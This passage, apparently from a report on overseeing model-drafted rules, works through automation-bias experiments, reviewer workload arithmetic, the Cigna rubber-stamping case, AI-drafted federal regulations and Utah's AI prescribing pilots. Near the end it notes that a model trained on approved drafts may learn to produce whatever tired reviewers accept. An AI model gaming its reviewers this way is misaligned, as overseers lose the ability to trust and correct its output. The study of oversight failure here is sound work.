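Amazon limited the number of flaws it processed to avoid overwhelming the engineers who review the rules. An engineer with ten hours a week for review can give 20 rules half an hour each or 100 rules six minutes each. Amazon reports a 336% productivity advantage over manual rule writing even with this limit, but doesn't report how long engineers spend on each rule. A stricter automatic filter would also reduce the number of rules to review. When Garg and colleagues raised the cut-off on the judge's combined score, they removed many rules that would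 have failed the address check and kept most of those that would have passed. But each sound rule lost this way may leave a flaw without a rule to cover it, and nobody will notice unless they examine the rejected drafts.

### What filtering leaves behind

Filters remove the mistakes that are easiest to test for, so the ones that remain are harder to see. Suppose 20 of 100 draft rules are wrong. Of these, 12 have an obvious mistake, such as the wrong field, and 8 have lost an exception. An expert who catches 90% of the obvious mistakes and 25% of the lost exceptions will miss about seven wrong rules. If a filter first removes ten of the rules with obvious mistakes and no others, the expert will miss about six. But if the label "passed all tests" makes the expert less careful, so that the two catch rates fall to 50% and 10%, the expert will miss about eight, which is more than without the filter.

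| | No filter | With filter | With filter and a less careful expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rules among those shown | 20 of 100 | 10 of 90 | 10 of 90 |
| Wrong rules the expert catches | 12.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| Catch rate | 64% | 38% | 18% |
| Wrong rules approved | 7.2 | 6.2 | 8.2 |

In the second column, the expert finds each kind of mistake as often as before, but the overall catch rate falls from 64% to 38%. A manager who compared the two rates might wrongly conclude that the expert had become careless. The filter still helps, because fewer wrong rules take effect. In the last column, the filter does harm, because one more wrong rule takes effect than with no filter. Even without a label, rarer errors could push reviewers in this direction by making them demand stronger evidence before they reject a rule.

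The drop in the last column is invented, and no published study appears to have measured how such a label affects experts who review rules. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people fixed only 39% of the silent defects in code that had passed its automatic checks. But no group reviewed the same code without those checks, so the experiment can't show whether the passed checks made people less careful.

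Liu and Gao (2026) tested automated reviewers directly in *Trusting the Tool*. They had 11 model configurations look for security flaws in program code, in 16,572 audits. The models also received notes from an analysis tool, some deliberately false. The false notes were either false assurances, which claimed that a missing safety check was present, or false alarms, which claimed that an existing check was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered accuracy. One model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

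When asked to check the false assurances, that model refuted 76% of the individual claims. Liu and Gao therefore had it verify each claim in a separate step before the audit, then showed it which claims the code contradicted. In a test on new code, its accuracy under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, which could be chance. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify initially raised accuracy by 18 points, but on new code the gain shrank to 8 points and was no longer statistically significant.

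These results are about models, and human experts may react differently to a tool's assurances. The results suggest that a model judge should assess a rule without being told which tests it has passed. Amazon's judge works this way, since it receives only the description of the flaw and the rule.

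## Do changes to how experts review make them catch more?

An organisation can withhold information from human reviewers too, including the model's answer. Experts who commit to a judgement before seeing the model's answer can't use it as their starting point, and any disagreement shows them where to look again. Psychologists class this as *cognitive forcing*, a measure that interrupts a quick decision to make the person think. Checklists and compulsory pauses are other examples.

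### Deciding first: an early success

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed photographs of meals to 199 people recruited online and asked them to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement. A simulated AI system made suggestions, but for a quarter of the meals it suggested replacing an ingredient that wasn't the main source of carbohydrate.

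Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Under cognitive forcing, participants had to answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before seeing either.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the system was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

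Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those meals. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed. The averages imply that participants under forcing did slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67%, against 72% without it), so part of the gain may come from a general reluctance to follow the AI.

The 27% figure also combines all three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so deciding first may have worked no better than a 30-second wait.

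Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so if an organisation lets reviewers vote for their favourite review form, they may catch fewer errors.

### The heart-sound trial

Answering before seeing an AI system's verdict did not help experts in a trial reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026). Forty-eight physicians, 18 of them final-year students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The other half listened and gave their own answer, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

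The researchers told everyone that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, the researchers also showed a picture of the sound wave from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

In that last block, where the system was always wrong, physicians who decided before seeing its verdict got 52% right, and those who saw the verdict first got 65%. The researchers had predicted the opposite. The first group's unaided answers did not get worse over the four blocks, but their final answers did. Every switch to the system's verdict in the last block replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

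The trial is evidence against the idea that deciding first protects experts from a failing system, but it doesn't establish that deciding first does harm. With 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, the 95% interval for the 13-point gap runs from about −2 to 27, and over all four blocks the groups did about equally well. Only 6 of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

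### Why a first answer may not survive

Giving way was reasonable in view of what the physicians had been told. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time alone and believes that the system is right 96% of the time. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the chance that it is the system is

(0.96 × 0.25) ÷ (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75) = 0.24 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 89%

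An expert who decides before seeing the system's answer can then tell whether the two disagree, but not which is right. Schlicker and colleagues found that physicians' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the system, as one would expect if they blamed themselves.

The benefit of deciding first depends on two things:

catch rate = share of wrong drafts for which the reviewer's own answer is right × share of those answers that the reviewer keeps

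In the meal experiment, people without AI were right on 49% of the meals that the system got wrong. Participants under forcing were right on 27%, a little over half that rate, and those who saw the suggestion immediately were right on 8%, about a sixth of it. Forcing can't help reviewers who would have been wrong alone, and it does little for those who know the answer but then abandon it, as some of the physicians did.

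The two tasks also differed in how easily people could settle a disagreement with the system. A participant in the meal experiment could look at the photograph again and see the ingredient missing from the system's list, while a physician who replayed the recording would only hear the same ambiguous sound. This could explain the conflicting results, but so could other differences. The meal experiment used laypeople and mixed errors with correct suggestions, while the physicians worked with a system that was getting steadily worse.

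Rule review resembles the meal task when the policy is clear. A reviewer who has noted "utilities are exempt" and can't find the exemption in the draft can check the policy. Review is more like the heart-sound task when the policy doesn't address the point and the reviewer has only an impression, such as that 5,000 is too low.

Other results are discouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements of violence risk. They failed especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar difference on only one measure. When the system was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient, but only those who enjoy effortful thinking became significantly better at also choosing the best replacement. *Who Does What?*,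 a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, mentions work in which forcing made automation bias worse.

### What deciding first costs

Good advice can have less effect when experts see it only after making their own decision. In a 2026 trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, 70 physicians diagnosed written cases with an assistant built on GPT-4. Those who decided first scored 75% before they saw its analysis and 82% afterwards, while those who saw its analysis first scored 85%. The 3-point gap could be chance (95% interval −2 to 8). But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the analysis first scored 9 points higher (1 to 16). On its own, the assistant scored well above unaided physicians, and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial mostly measures how well physicians used good advice.

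Deciding first took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded six participants who hadn't followed the instructions. The assistant also received the physician's answer before giving its own, supposedly independent one. In a sample of cases, its analysis contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the assistant did. Reviewers of rules should therefore not show the model their notes until it has finished its draft.

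A first judgement can also make a shared mistake harder to notice. *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted and accepted AI triage recommendations more when these matched their own judgement. If the reviewer and the model both omit the clause about changed bank details, the match will look like confirmation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory verification can make a person more attached to a mistaken first view, use up scarce time or become a formality.

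### Pauses and written reasons

A half-minute pause is easy to introduce, but although that is long enough to form a view about a plate of food, it is too short for a policy with two exceptions. People reviewing rules would probably use the pause for other work, such as answering email.

Written reasons should work better in theory, because a reviewer who has to explain why a rule is right may discover that they don't know, but none of these experiments tested them separately. They are easy to fake, since "consistent with policy" fits any rule. At three minutes each, they would also add five hours to the review of 100 rules. A form with fields for the relevant passage and one invoice the reviewer tested the rule on would be harder to fill in without checking the rule.

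### Would a second reviewer catch the rest?

If two reviewers each miss 25% of wrong rules and their misses are independent, together they miss only about 6% (0.25 × 0.25). If they always miss the same rules, adding the second reviewer leaves the miss rate at 25%.

Reviewers can share blind spots even if they never confer. Suppose that 16 of 20 wrong rules contain a visible mistake, and each reviewer misses such mistakes 10% of the time. The other four leave out an exception, which each reviewer misses 85% of the time. On average, each reviewer misses 5 of the 20 wrong rules, or 25%.

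| How the two reviewers fail | Wrong rules that both miss |
|---|---|
| Independently | 6% |
| Independently within each kind of mistake | 15% |
| On the same rules | 25% |

In the middle row, nearly all the rules that pass review have lost an exception. Experts can agree on an error even when they review independently, as when 12 experts all accepted the same false explanation of DNA copying.

A second reviewer also rejects some sound rules. If each rejects 3 of 80 and either can block a rule, together they reject about 6. Requiring both to object would avoid this, but two independent reviewers would then catch 56% of errors, less than one reviewer alone.

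In a flight simulation experiment, Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, found that two-person crews made as many errors as people working alone. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, the 144 participants were students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. An automated aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions, which the participants could have checked against instruments they knew were always right. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, and having a partner made no significant difference.

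That result is weaker evidence against a second reviewer than it may seem. The partners watched the same screen at the same time, one worked all the controls, and the other also had multiplication problems to solve. Each could assume the other was watching. A second reviewer who works separately and doesn't know the first verdict is less able to rely on the other reviewer in this way. However, no published experiment appears to have tested such a reviewer on model-written rules.

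An organisation could make the two reviewers less likely to miss the same errors by giving them different jobs. One could check the rule against the policy, while the other looks at past invoices whose outcome the rule would change. To test whether this helps, the organisation could plant errors and compare the share that both reviewers miss with the share expected if their misses were independent.

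One reviewer could also be assigned to argue against the rule. That reviewer would succeed by finding a fault, and this pressure to object may lead them to attack sound rules as well, so they should have to show a case that the rule gets wrong. Little direct evidence supports this idea either. The closest support is the older experiment in which telling people to consider both sides roughly halved one-sided arguments.

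### Training and accountability

Skitka also compared three kinds of instruction. Some participants learned that they could check the aid, and others that they had to. A third group learned that people tend to make errors of omission and commission with such aids, and how to avoid these errors.

| Instruction | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| Could check | 3.84 |
| Must check | 3.31 |
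| Learned about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

Only the lesson about errors made a reliable difference, and even then participants followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages had no effect. No kind of training reduced errors of omission. This is a bad sign for rule review, because automated checks usually don't flag a lost exception. Skitka's study counted only errors, so the participants who did best may also have ignored more correct instructions.

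The wording of a warning may matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute found across three experiments in a medical setting that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI system, and that stressing its risk of error worked better than stating its accuracy. The physicians in the heart-sound trial heard that the AI was "96% accurate". They might have kept more of their own answers if they had heard that it was "wrong once in 25 times". But a warning doesn't identify which rule is wrong. *A Forensic Science-Based Model* (2025), on bias in forensic mental health assessments, argues that self-awareness is not enough and experts need structured steps imposed from outside.

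Making people accountable for their decisions has had mixed results. In a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, making airline pilots accountable for their performance in simulated flights had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have already been more careful. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a combat simulation with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid, except those who were accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* reports that reminding people of their responsibility for a hiring decision didn't help.

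Requiring a signature on an approval form most resembles the conditions that failed, because it makes reviewers responsible without giving them anything new to check. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots often "remembered" warning signs that had not been there. An organisation that wants to know what a reviewer checked should therefore record it during the review rather than ask after something has gone wrong.

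### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

Under all these changes, an expert still looks at every draft. Experiments with radiologists suggest leaving some cases to the AI system and others to the expert alone. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023, last revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions.

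The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when they gave a condition a very low probability and hurt when they gave it an intermediate one. Radiologists gave the predictions too little weight overall and treated them as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same image. A faint shadow that slightly raised both the radiologist's and the system's estimates of disease would thus count twice.

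Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case. It was usually the system alone or the radiologist alone, and seldom the radiologist with the system's prediction. In an earlier revision of the study, they calculated that if a missed diagnosis was very harmful, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without AI assistance.

The system was an image classifier from 2019, and the analysis covered one condition at a time. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with a panel of five experienced radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues say the result may not hold for generative AI.

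The separate fact-checking study by Agarwal and colleagues, which did use a language model, found a similar result. The best policy used the model's answer when its confidence was high and sent the other statements to people. Showing those people the model's prediction barely improved the results. The participants worked with GPT-4o in 2024. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the researchers estimate that the best division of work would be barely more accurate than using the model alone.

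Dividing the work on rules would mean that some drafts take effect after automatic tests alone, while experts write or closely review the others. Suppose a score sorts 100 drafts into 60 that contain 3 wrong rules and 40 that contain 17. A reviewer with ten hours could spend six minutes on every draft or fifteen minutes on each of the 40 riskier ones. If a six-minute review catches half of the wrong rules and a fifteen-minute review catches 80%, 10 wrong rules get through under the first plan and about 6 under the second. The second plan lets fewer through as long as the longer review catches more than about 59% of the wrong rules in the riskier group.

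This works only if a score separates good drafts from bad ones and an unreviewed rule does little harm when it is wrong, so an expert should still see any rule that refuses payment. Experts can also help when they know something the system doesn't. In the radiology experiment, radiologists were more accurate when they had patients' clinical histories, which the system didn't have. People should therefore handle rules that depend on facts outside the written policy, such as a recent change of electricity company.

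### A procedure for the invoice rule

The more promising of these ideas can be combined into one procedure for drafts that do go to an expert. The procedure could be applied, for example, to a policy that requires a clerk to check any invoice above 5,000 from a new supplier. Utilities are exempt unless their bank details have changed.

1. Read the policy with the draft closed. Write down the limit, the meaning of "new supplier" and every "unless".
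2. Write down the right result for a few unchecked invoices from new suppliers: hold 6,000 from an ordinary firm, pay 4,900 from the same firm, pay 6,000 from a utility, and hold 6,000 from a utility whose bank details have changed.
3. Open the draft and mark every difference from the notes. Settle each one by going back to the policy, and never by choosing a figure halfway between the two.
4. Run the draft on the invoices from step 2. Then look for another invoice that the draft and the policy would treat differently.
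5. Record the verdict, the passage that supports it and the invoices tried. If unsure, pass the draft to a second reviewer without revealing any opinion of it.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Notes before the draft | Tested on single decisions, with mixed results |
| Expected results for chosen invoices | Inferred from how test cases expose lost exceptions |
| Return to the source | Inferred from the contrast between the meal and heart-sound experiments |
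| Search for a case that breaks the rule | Nearly all the fixes in the programming experiment followed such a search, but nobody assigned people at random to make one |
| Second reviewer who doesn't know the first opinion | Inferred from the arithmetic of independent misses |

No one has tested the whole procedure, or any of its steps, on experts reviewing model-written rules. The first two steps might take ten minutes per rule, or nearly 17 hours for 100 rules if the reviewer starts afresh each time. But the notes are about the policy, so a reviewer can reuse them for every draft based on it, and the four invoices can serve as automatic tests for later versions.

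## When do workload, incentives and law turn review into a formality?

An organisation that gives its experts too little time for such a procedure will still get approvals, because reviewers can read the rules faster.

### Minutes per rule

The time available for each rule is a simple quotient:

minutes per rule = weekly review hours × 60 ÷ rules proposed per week

Suppose a model drafts 60 rules a week for a large payments firm, and three experts have ten hours each to review them. A year later the model drafts 300, and the firm has added six hours of review time.

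| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Rules a week | 60 | 300 |
| Review hours a week | 30 | 36 |
| Minutes per rule | 30 | 7 |
| Wrong rules, at 20% | 12 | 60 |
| Wrong rules approved | 3 | 30 |

The last row assumes that 60% of the wrong rules contain a visible mistake and the rest omit an exception. A reviewer with half an hour per rule catches 90% of the visible mistakes and 50% of the omissions. A reviewer with seven minutes can read the rule but has hardly any time to read its source, so the rates fall to 80% and 5%. These rates are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. With five times as many proposals, the firm approves about ten times as many wrong rules, because it receives more of them and catches a smaller share. The model's error rate would have to fall from 20% to about 2% to bring the number of wrong approvals back to three.

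If the experts insist on half an hour per rule, they finish 72 a week and the other 228 join the queue. After ten weeks the queue holds 2,280 rules, more than seven months' work. Few managers would tolerate that for long, so the firm has to hire reviewers, let some rules through without review or draft fewer, as Amazon did with RuleForge.

A firm that does none of these may not notice when review stops working. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't rise when the work becomes more complex. It also warns that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people adapt to whatever is measured. For example, reviewers who know they are being timed can leave a form open to make the review look longer.

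### Why approving is the easy choice

Reviewers can often approve a rule by recording only their name and the date, but to reject it they must give reasons, which the people who wanted the rule can dispute. Signing should make reviewers careful, since they get the blame if the rule goes wrong, but this works only if somebody discovers the error and traces it to them.

Suppose a rejection costs the reviewer 30 extra minutes, one wrong approval in ten is ever traced back, and the reviewer would work 20 extra hours (1,200 minutes) to avoid the blame. If the chance that a rule is wrong is p, approving it costs the reviewer on average

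p × 0.1 × 1,200 = 120p minutes

This is less than 30 minutes whenever p is below 25%. A reviewer who considers only their own workload and reputation will therefore approve a rule they believe has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the firm loses 100 hours to each wrong rule, it would want the reviewer to spend those 30 minutes on any rule with more than a 0.5% chance of being wrong, ignoring the harm from delaying a sound one.

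Doubling the blame would lower the reviewer's cut-off to 12.5%, but the reviewer would then reject more sound rules too. The firm could also require the same evidence for an approval as for a rejection, so that reviewers would have to look at the source either way. If rejecting then took only ten minutes longer than approving, the cut-off would fall to about 8%.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

In 2023, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on a system at the health insurer Cigna in which a reviewer's approval took almost no effort. Cigna kept a list, called PXDX, of the tests and procedures it accepted for each illness. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and a company doctor signed the refusals. Many states require such a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and regulators said they expected the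 doctor to examine the patient's records.

Former employees said that the doctors saw no records and signed in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one doctor said. Internal documents showed more than 300,000 refusals in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total. Spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time over those two months. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that period. Every month the doctors received a scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

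The savings depended on the doctors' speed. Former executives said that processing a refusal in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, so spending a few hundred dollars on each review would have cost more than the refusals saved.

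One error was discovered because the patient, Nick van Terheyden, was a physician and kept appealing. Cigna had refused to pay $350 for a blood test that confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although one would have been hard to document without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his file and found that the test was justified.

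Nobody knows how many of the other refusals were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals unchallenged. In a follow-up, ProPublica reported that a congressional committee chair said about 80% of appealed refusals in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned. That rate can't be applied to PXDX because it comes from a different process and patients probably appeal the refusals they have the best chance of overturning.

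Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the PXDX system speeds up payment and that no patient loses care, since the reviews happen after treatment. Patients in California sued the company over PXDX in July 2023.

The Cigna case differs from rule review because the doctors signed individual refusals and no language model was involved. But the list was a set of rules, and Cigna reviewed one of them when it decided to add the nerve test. If a condition on such a list is wrong, a careful reviewer of the list could correct it once, sparing a careful doctor from correcting the same mistake thousands of times.

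### Regulations from a 20-minute draft

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Writing a complex regulation can take months or years. According to meeting notes, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and be ready for the White House's regulatory office within 30 days. "We want good enough," he said. At a demonstration for staff, the presenter estimated Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work, and one employee concluded that the staff's job would be to proofread.

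Under that estimate, staff would have little time for checking. Suppose a regulation used to take 1,000 staff hours, including 200 spent comparing it with existing law. If staff keep only 10% of the work, they have 100 hours for everything, half of what the comparison alone used to take. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 attorneys.

The only error that surfaced was in the demonstration, where the draft seemed to lack the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part with legal force. Any rule writer would notice that. Staff were more worried about mistakes that take knowledge of statutes and case law to spot. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, but outsiders couldn't check it for such mistakes because it was still unpublished. Neither Zerzan nor the department responded to ProPublica's questions.

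Other officials wanted help repealing rules. A leaked 2025 presentation by the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, proposed eliminating half of all federal regulations and having software draft the documents "for attorneys to edit". Neither Musk nor the team responded to questions about it. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

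Reviewing a proposed repeal can be harder than reviewing a new rule. If a regulation works, recent records contain few of the accidents it prevents, so the regulation looks unnecessary, much as asthma looked harmless in the pneumonia records. The attorney therefore has to know why the regulation exists, and that reason may be missing from a fluent draft arguing for repeal.

A federal regulation has protections that an invoice rule lacks. Other officials usually review it, the public can usually comment before it takes effect, and people rather than software mostly apply it. No figures are available on how long the attorneys had for each draft or how many errors they caught.

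### Loosening review in stages

Utah has tried to match the amount of review to the evidence that a system works. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the pilot's stages.

| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
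| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every prescription afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation to a clinician |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. It also sends the state monthly reports on patient numbers and outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company may not disclaim liability for harm caused by the system's output, so it has its own reason to want errors found.

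The weak point is the 95% target, because physicians who approve everything agree with the system 100% of the time. Agreement reveals how often the system is wrong only if the catch rate is known:

share of wrong prescriptions ≈ share rightly rejected ÷ catch rate

Suppose the state wants at most 5% of prescriptions to be wrong. The table shows the catch rate needed after 100 patients to support the conclusion that this limit is met, if every rejection was justified.

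| Prescriptions rejected | Agreement | Catch rate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 20% |
| 2 | 98% | 40% |
| 4 | 96% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 100% |

So if the physicians missed any wrong prescriptions, a system that only just meets the target gets more than 5% wrong. With so few patients, serious adverse events may also fail to appear by chance. Zero events among 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and zero among 500 with a rate of up to 0.6%.

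The first stage could supply the missing catch rate, because two physicians judge each prescription independently. Suppose the first physician rightly rejects four prescriptions and the second rightly rejects three, two of which the first also rejected. The first physician then caught two of the three errors the second found, or about 67%. If the first physician caught the same share of the errors the second missed, there were about six errors in total (4 × 3 ÷ 2), including one that neither physician caught. This total is too low if the physicians tend to miss the same errors, which seeded errors could reveal.

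In stage 2, even a perfect reviewer finds a mistake only after the patient has the prescription. Reviewing this late is reasonable if a week's delay does little harm, as with most acne creams, but it would be hard to defend for a rule that refuses food aid.

In stage 3, the size of the sample matters more than the reviewer's skill. Suppose the system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and gets five wrong for the same unusual reason. If a physician checks 10% of them and catches 75% of the errors in that sample, the chance of finding none of the five is 68%. Even if the physician caught every error in the sample, the chance would be 59%. The review of side effects might reveal some of the five errors, but a useless cream may have no side effects.

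An accounts department could introduce the invoice rule in the same way. A clerk would confirm each of the first 100 holds, check the next few hundred after they take effect, and then check only a sample. This would quickly expose a limit that is much too low, but it could easily miss that the rule has lost an exception that applies to few invoices, so the expert would still need to write a test case for that exception.

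### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the output, override or reverse it, and stay alert to automation bias and overreliance. Article 26 adds that organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

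These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and public benefits, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Organisations should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to their system.

It is also unclear how far the Act covers a rule that a model drafted and an expert approved. Its preamble excludes systems that automatically execute "rules defined solely by natural persons". A company might argue that the expert's approval makes the rule human-defined. That argument would be weak if the expert had approved the rule in four seconds, but the Act doesn't set a minimum amount of human work.

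Data protection law regulates decisions about individuals. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions with legal or similarly significant effects based "solely" on automated processing. Under European regulators' guidance, human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be a decision covered by Article 22 if a lender relies heavily on the score. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 puts a similar test into statute, defining a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

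These tests are poorly suited to rule review. Suppose an expert spends a day checking an eligibility rule, which is then used to refuse 2,000 families without anyone looking at their cases. The expert helped make the rule but didn't decide any family's claim, so each refusal would probably count as solely automated. If an official spent two minutes on each refusal, the refusals would be less likely to count as solely automated, even if the official never caught a mistake.

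None of these laws requires anyone to measure a catch rate. An organisation can document its reviewers' training, their authority to say no and their awareness of automation bias, and still not know whether those reviewers reject wrong rules more often than sound ones. By contrast, the EU sets a minimum catch rate for airport X-ray officers.

### Can a review requirement do harm?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and found two flaws. People mostly can't do what the policies ask, such as recognise when an algorithm is wrong. The policies also legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can point to the human reviewer instead of showing that the algorithm is fit for use. When something goes wrong, blame shifts from the people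 who chose the system to the reviewer.

An exchange over an earlier Utah pilot, in which software from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, shows how the second flaw might arise. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that because a physician reviewed every renewal, the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The letter gives no figures for the errors the physicians had caught. It says the state arranges for disagreements between physicians and the software to be analysed and scored for risk, but a software mistake that the physician approves produces no disagreement to analyse.

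The state's position was still better than having no review. The physicians could stop a dangerous renewal, and the plan was to review renewals for the first 250 patients in advance and for the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. A legal duty to review also gives regulators something to enforce. Maryland law demanded an objective review, which is the only reason the state's insurance regulator could say that Cigna's doctors would find it hard to comply with the law if they were "truly rubber-stamping".

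Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to present evidence that the planned oversight works, instead of simply removing the human. The public could then examine both the justification and the evidence. His argument is most convincing where nobody tests the reviewers. A law that kept the duty to review and also required agencies to publish catch rates and false rejection rates would address much of his argument, though people could still object to the algorithm itself, even if reviewers oversee it well.

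### Reviewers who no longer write rules

Even a well-tested reviewer may get worse over time. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who rely on AI systems lose the skills they need to supervise them. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the routine work that would keep operators in practice and leaves them with the rare, difficult cases.

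Most of the evidence on whether reviewers lose skill by relying on language models comes from studies of other tasks. People who wrote essays with a language model had reduced brain connectivity, but this doesn't show whether they became worse at finding errors. Experienced programmers who supervised AI agents assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and felt distant from code they had to review. Their work is closer to rule review, but taking shortcuts is a habit, which people can drop more easily than they can regain a lost skill.

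*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites better evidence of lost skill. In a Polish study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI aid and in 22% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. In another study, airline pilots in a simulator could still control the aircraft by hand quite well, but had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising instrument failures. Rule reviewers need the kind of skill the pilots had more trouble with, because they must notice when something is missing.

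One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document to evaluate, while an agent acts in real time through many steps. That reply is weaker for rules, because they don't change while the expert reads them. But experts who have always written their own rules draw on that experience when they review, and their successors may never gain it.

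Careless approvals can also make later drafts worse. If a company trains or adjusts its model on the assumption that approved drafts are good, the model may learn to produce whatever tired reviewers accept, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. The company could test whether approval is still a reliable sign of quality by occasionally planting errors to see if reviewers catch them, or by checking approved rules against the written policy.

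Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying task without AI, and that those who miss a seeded error take a break, change tasks or retrain. Practice takes time from an already full schedule. If each of the payments firm's three experts spent four hours a week writing a rule by hand, they would have 24 hours left between them to review the model's 300 drafts, or less than five minutes per draft.
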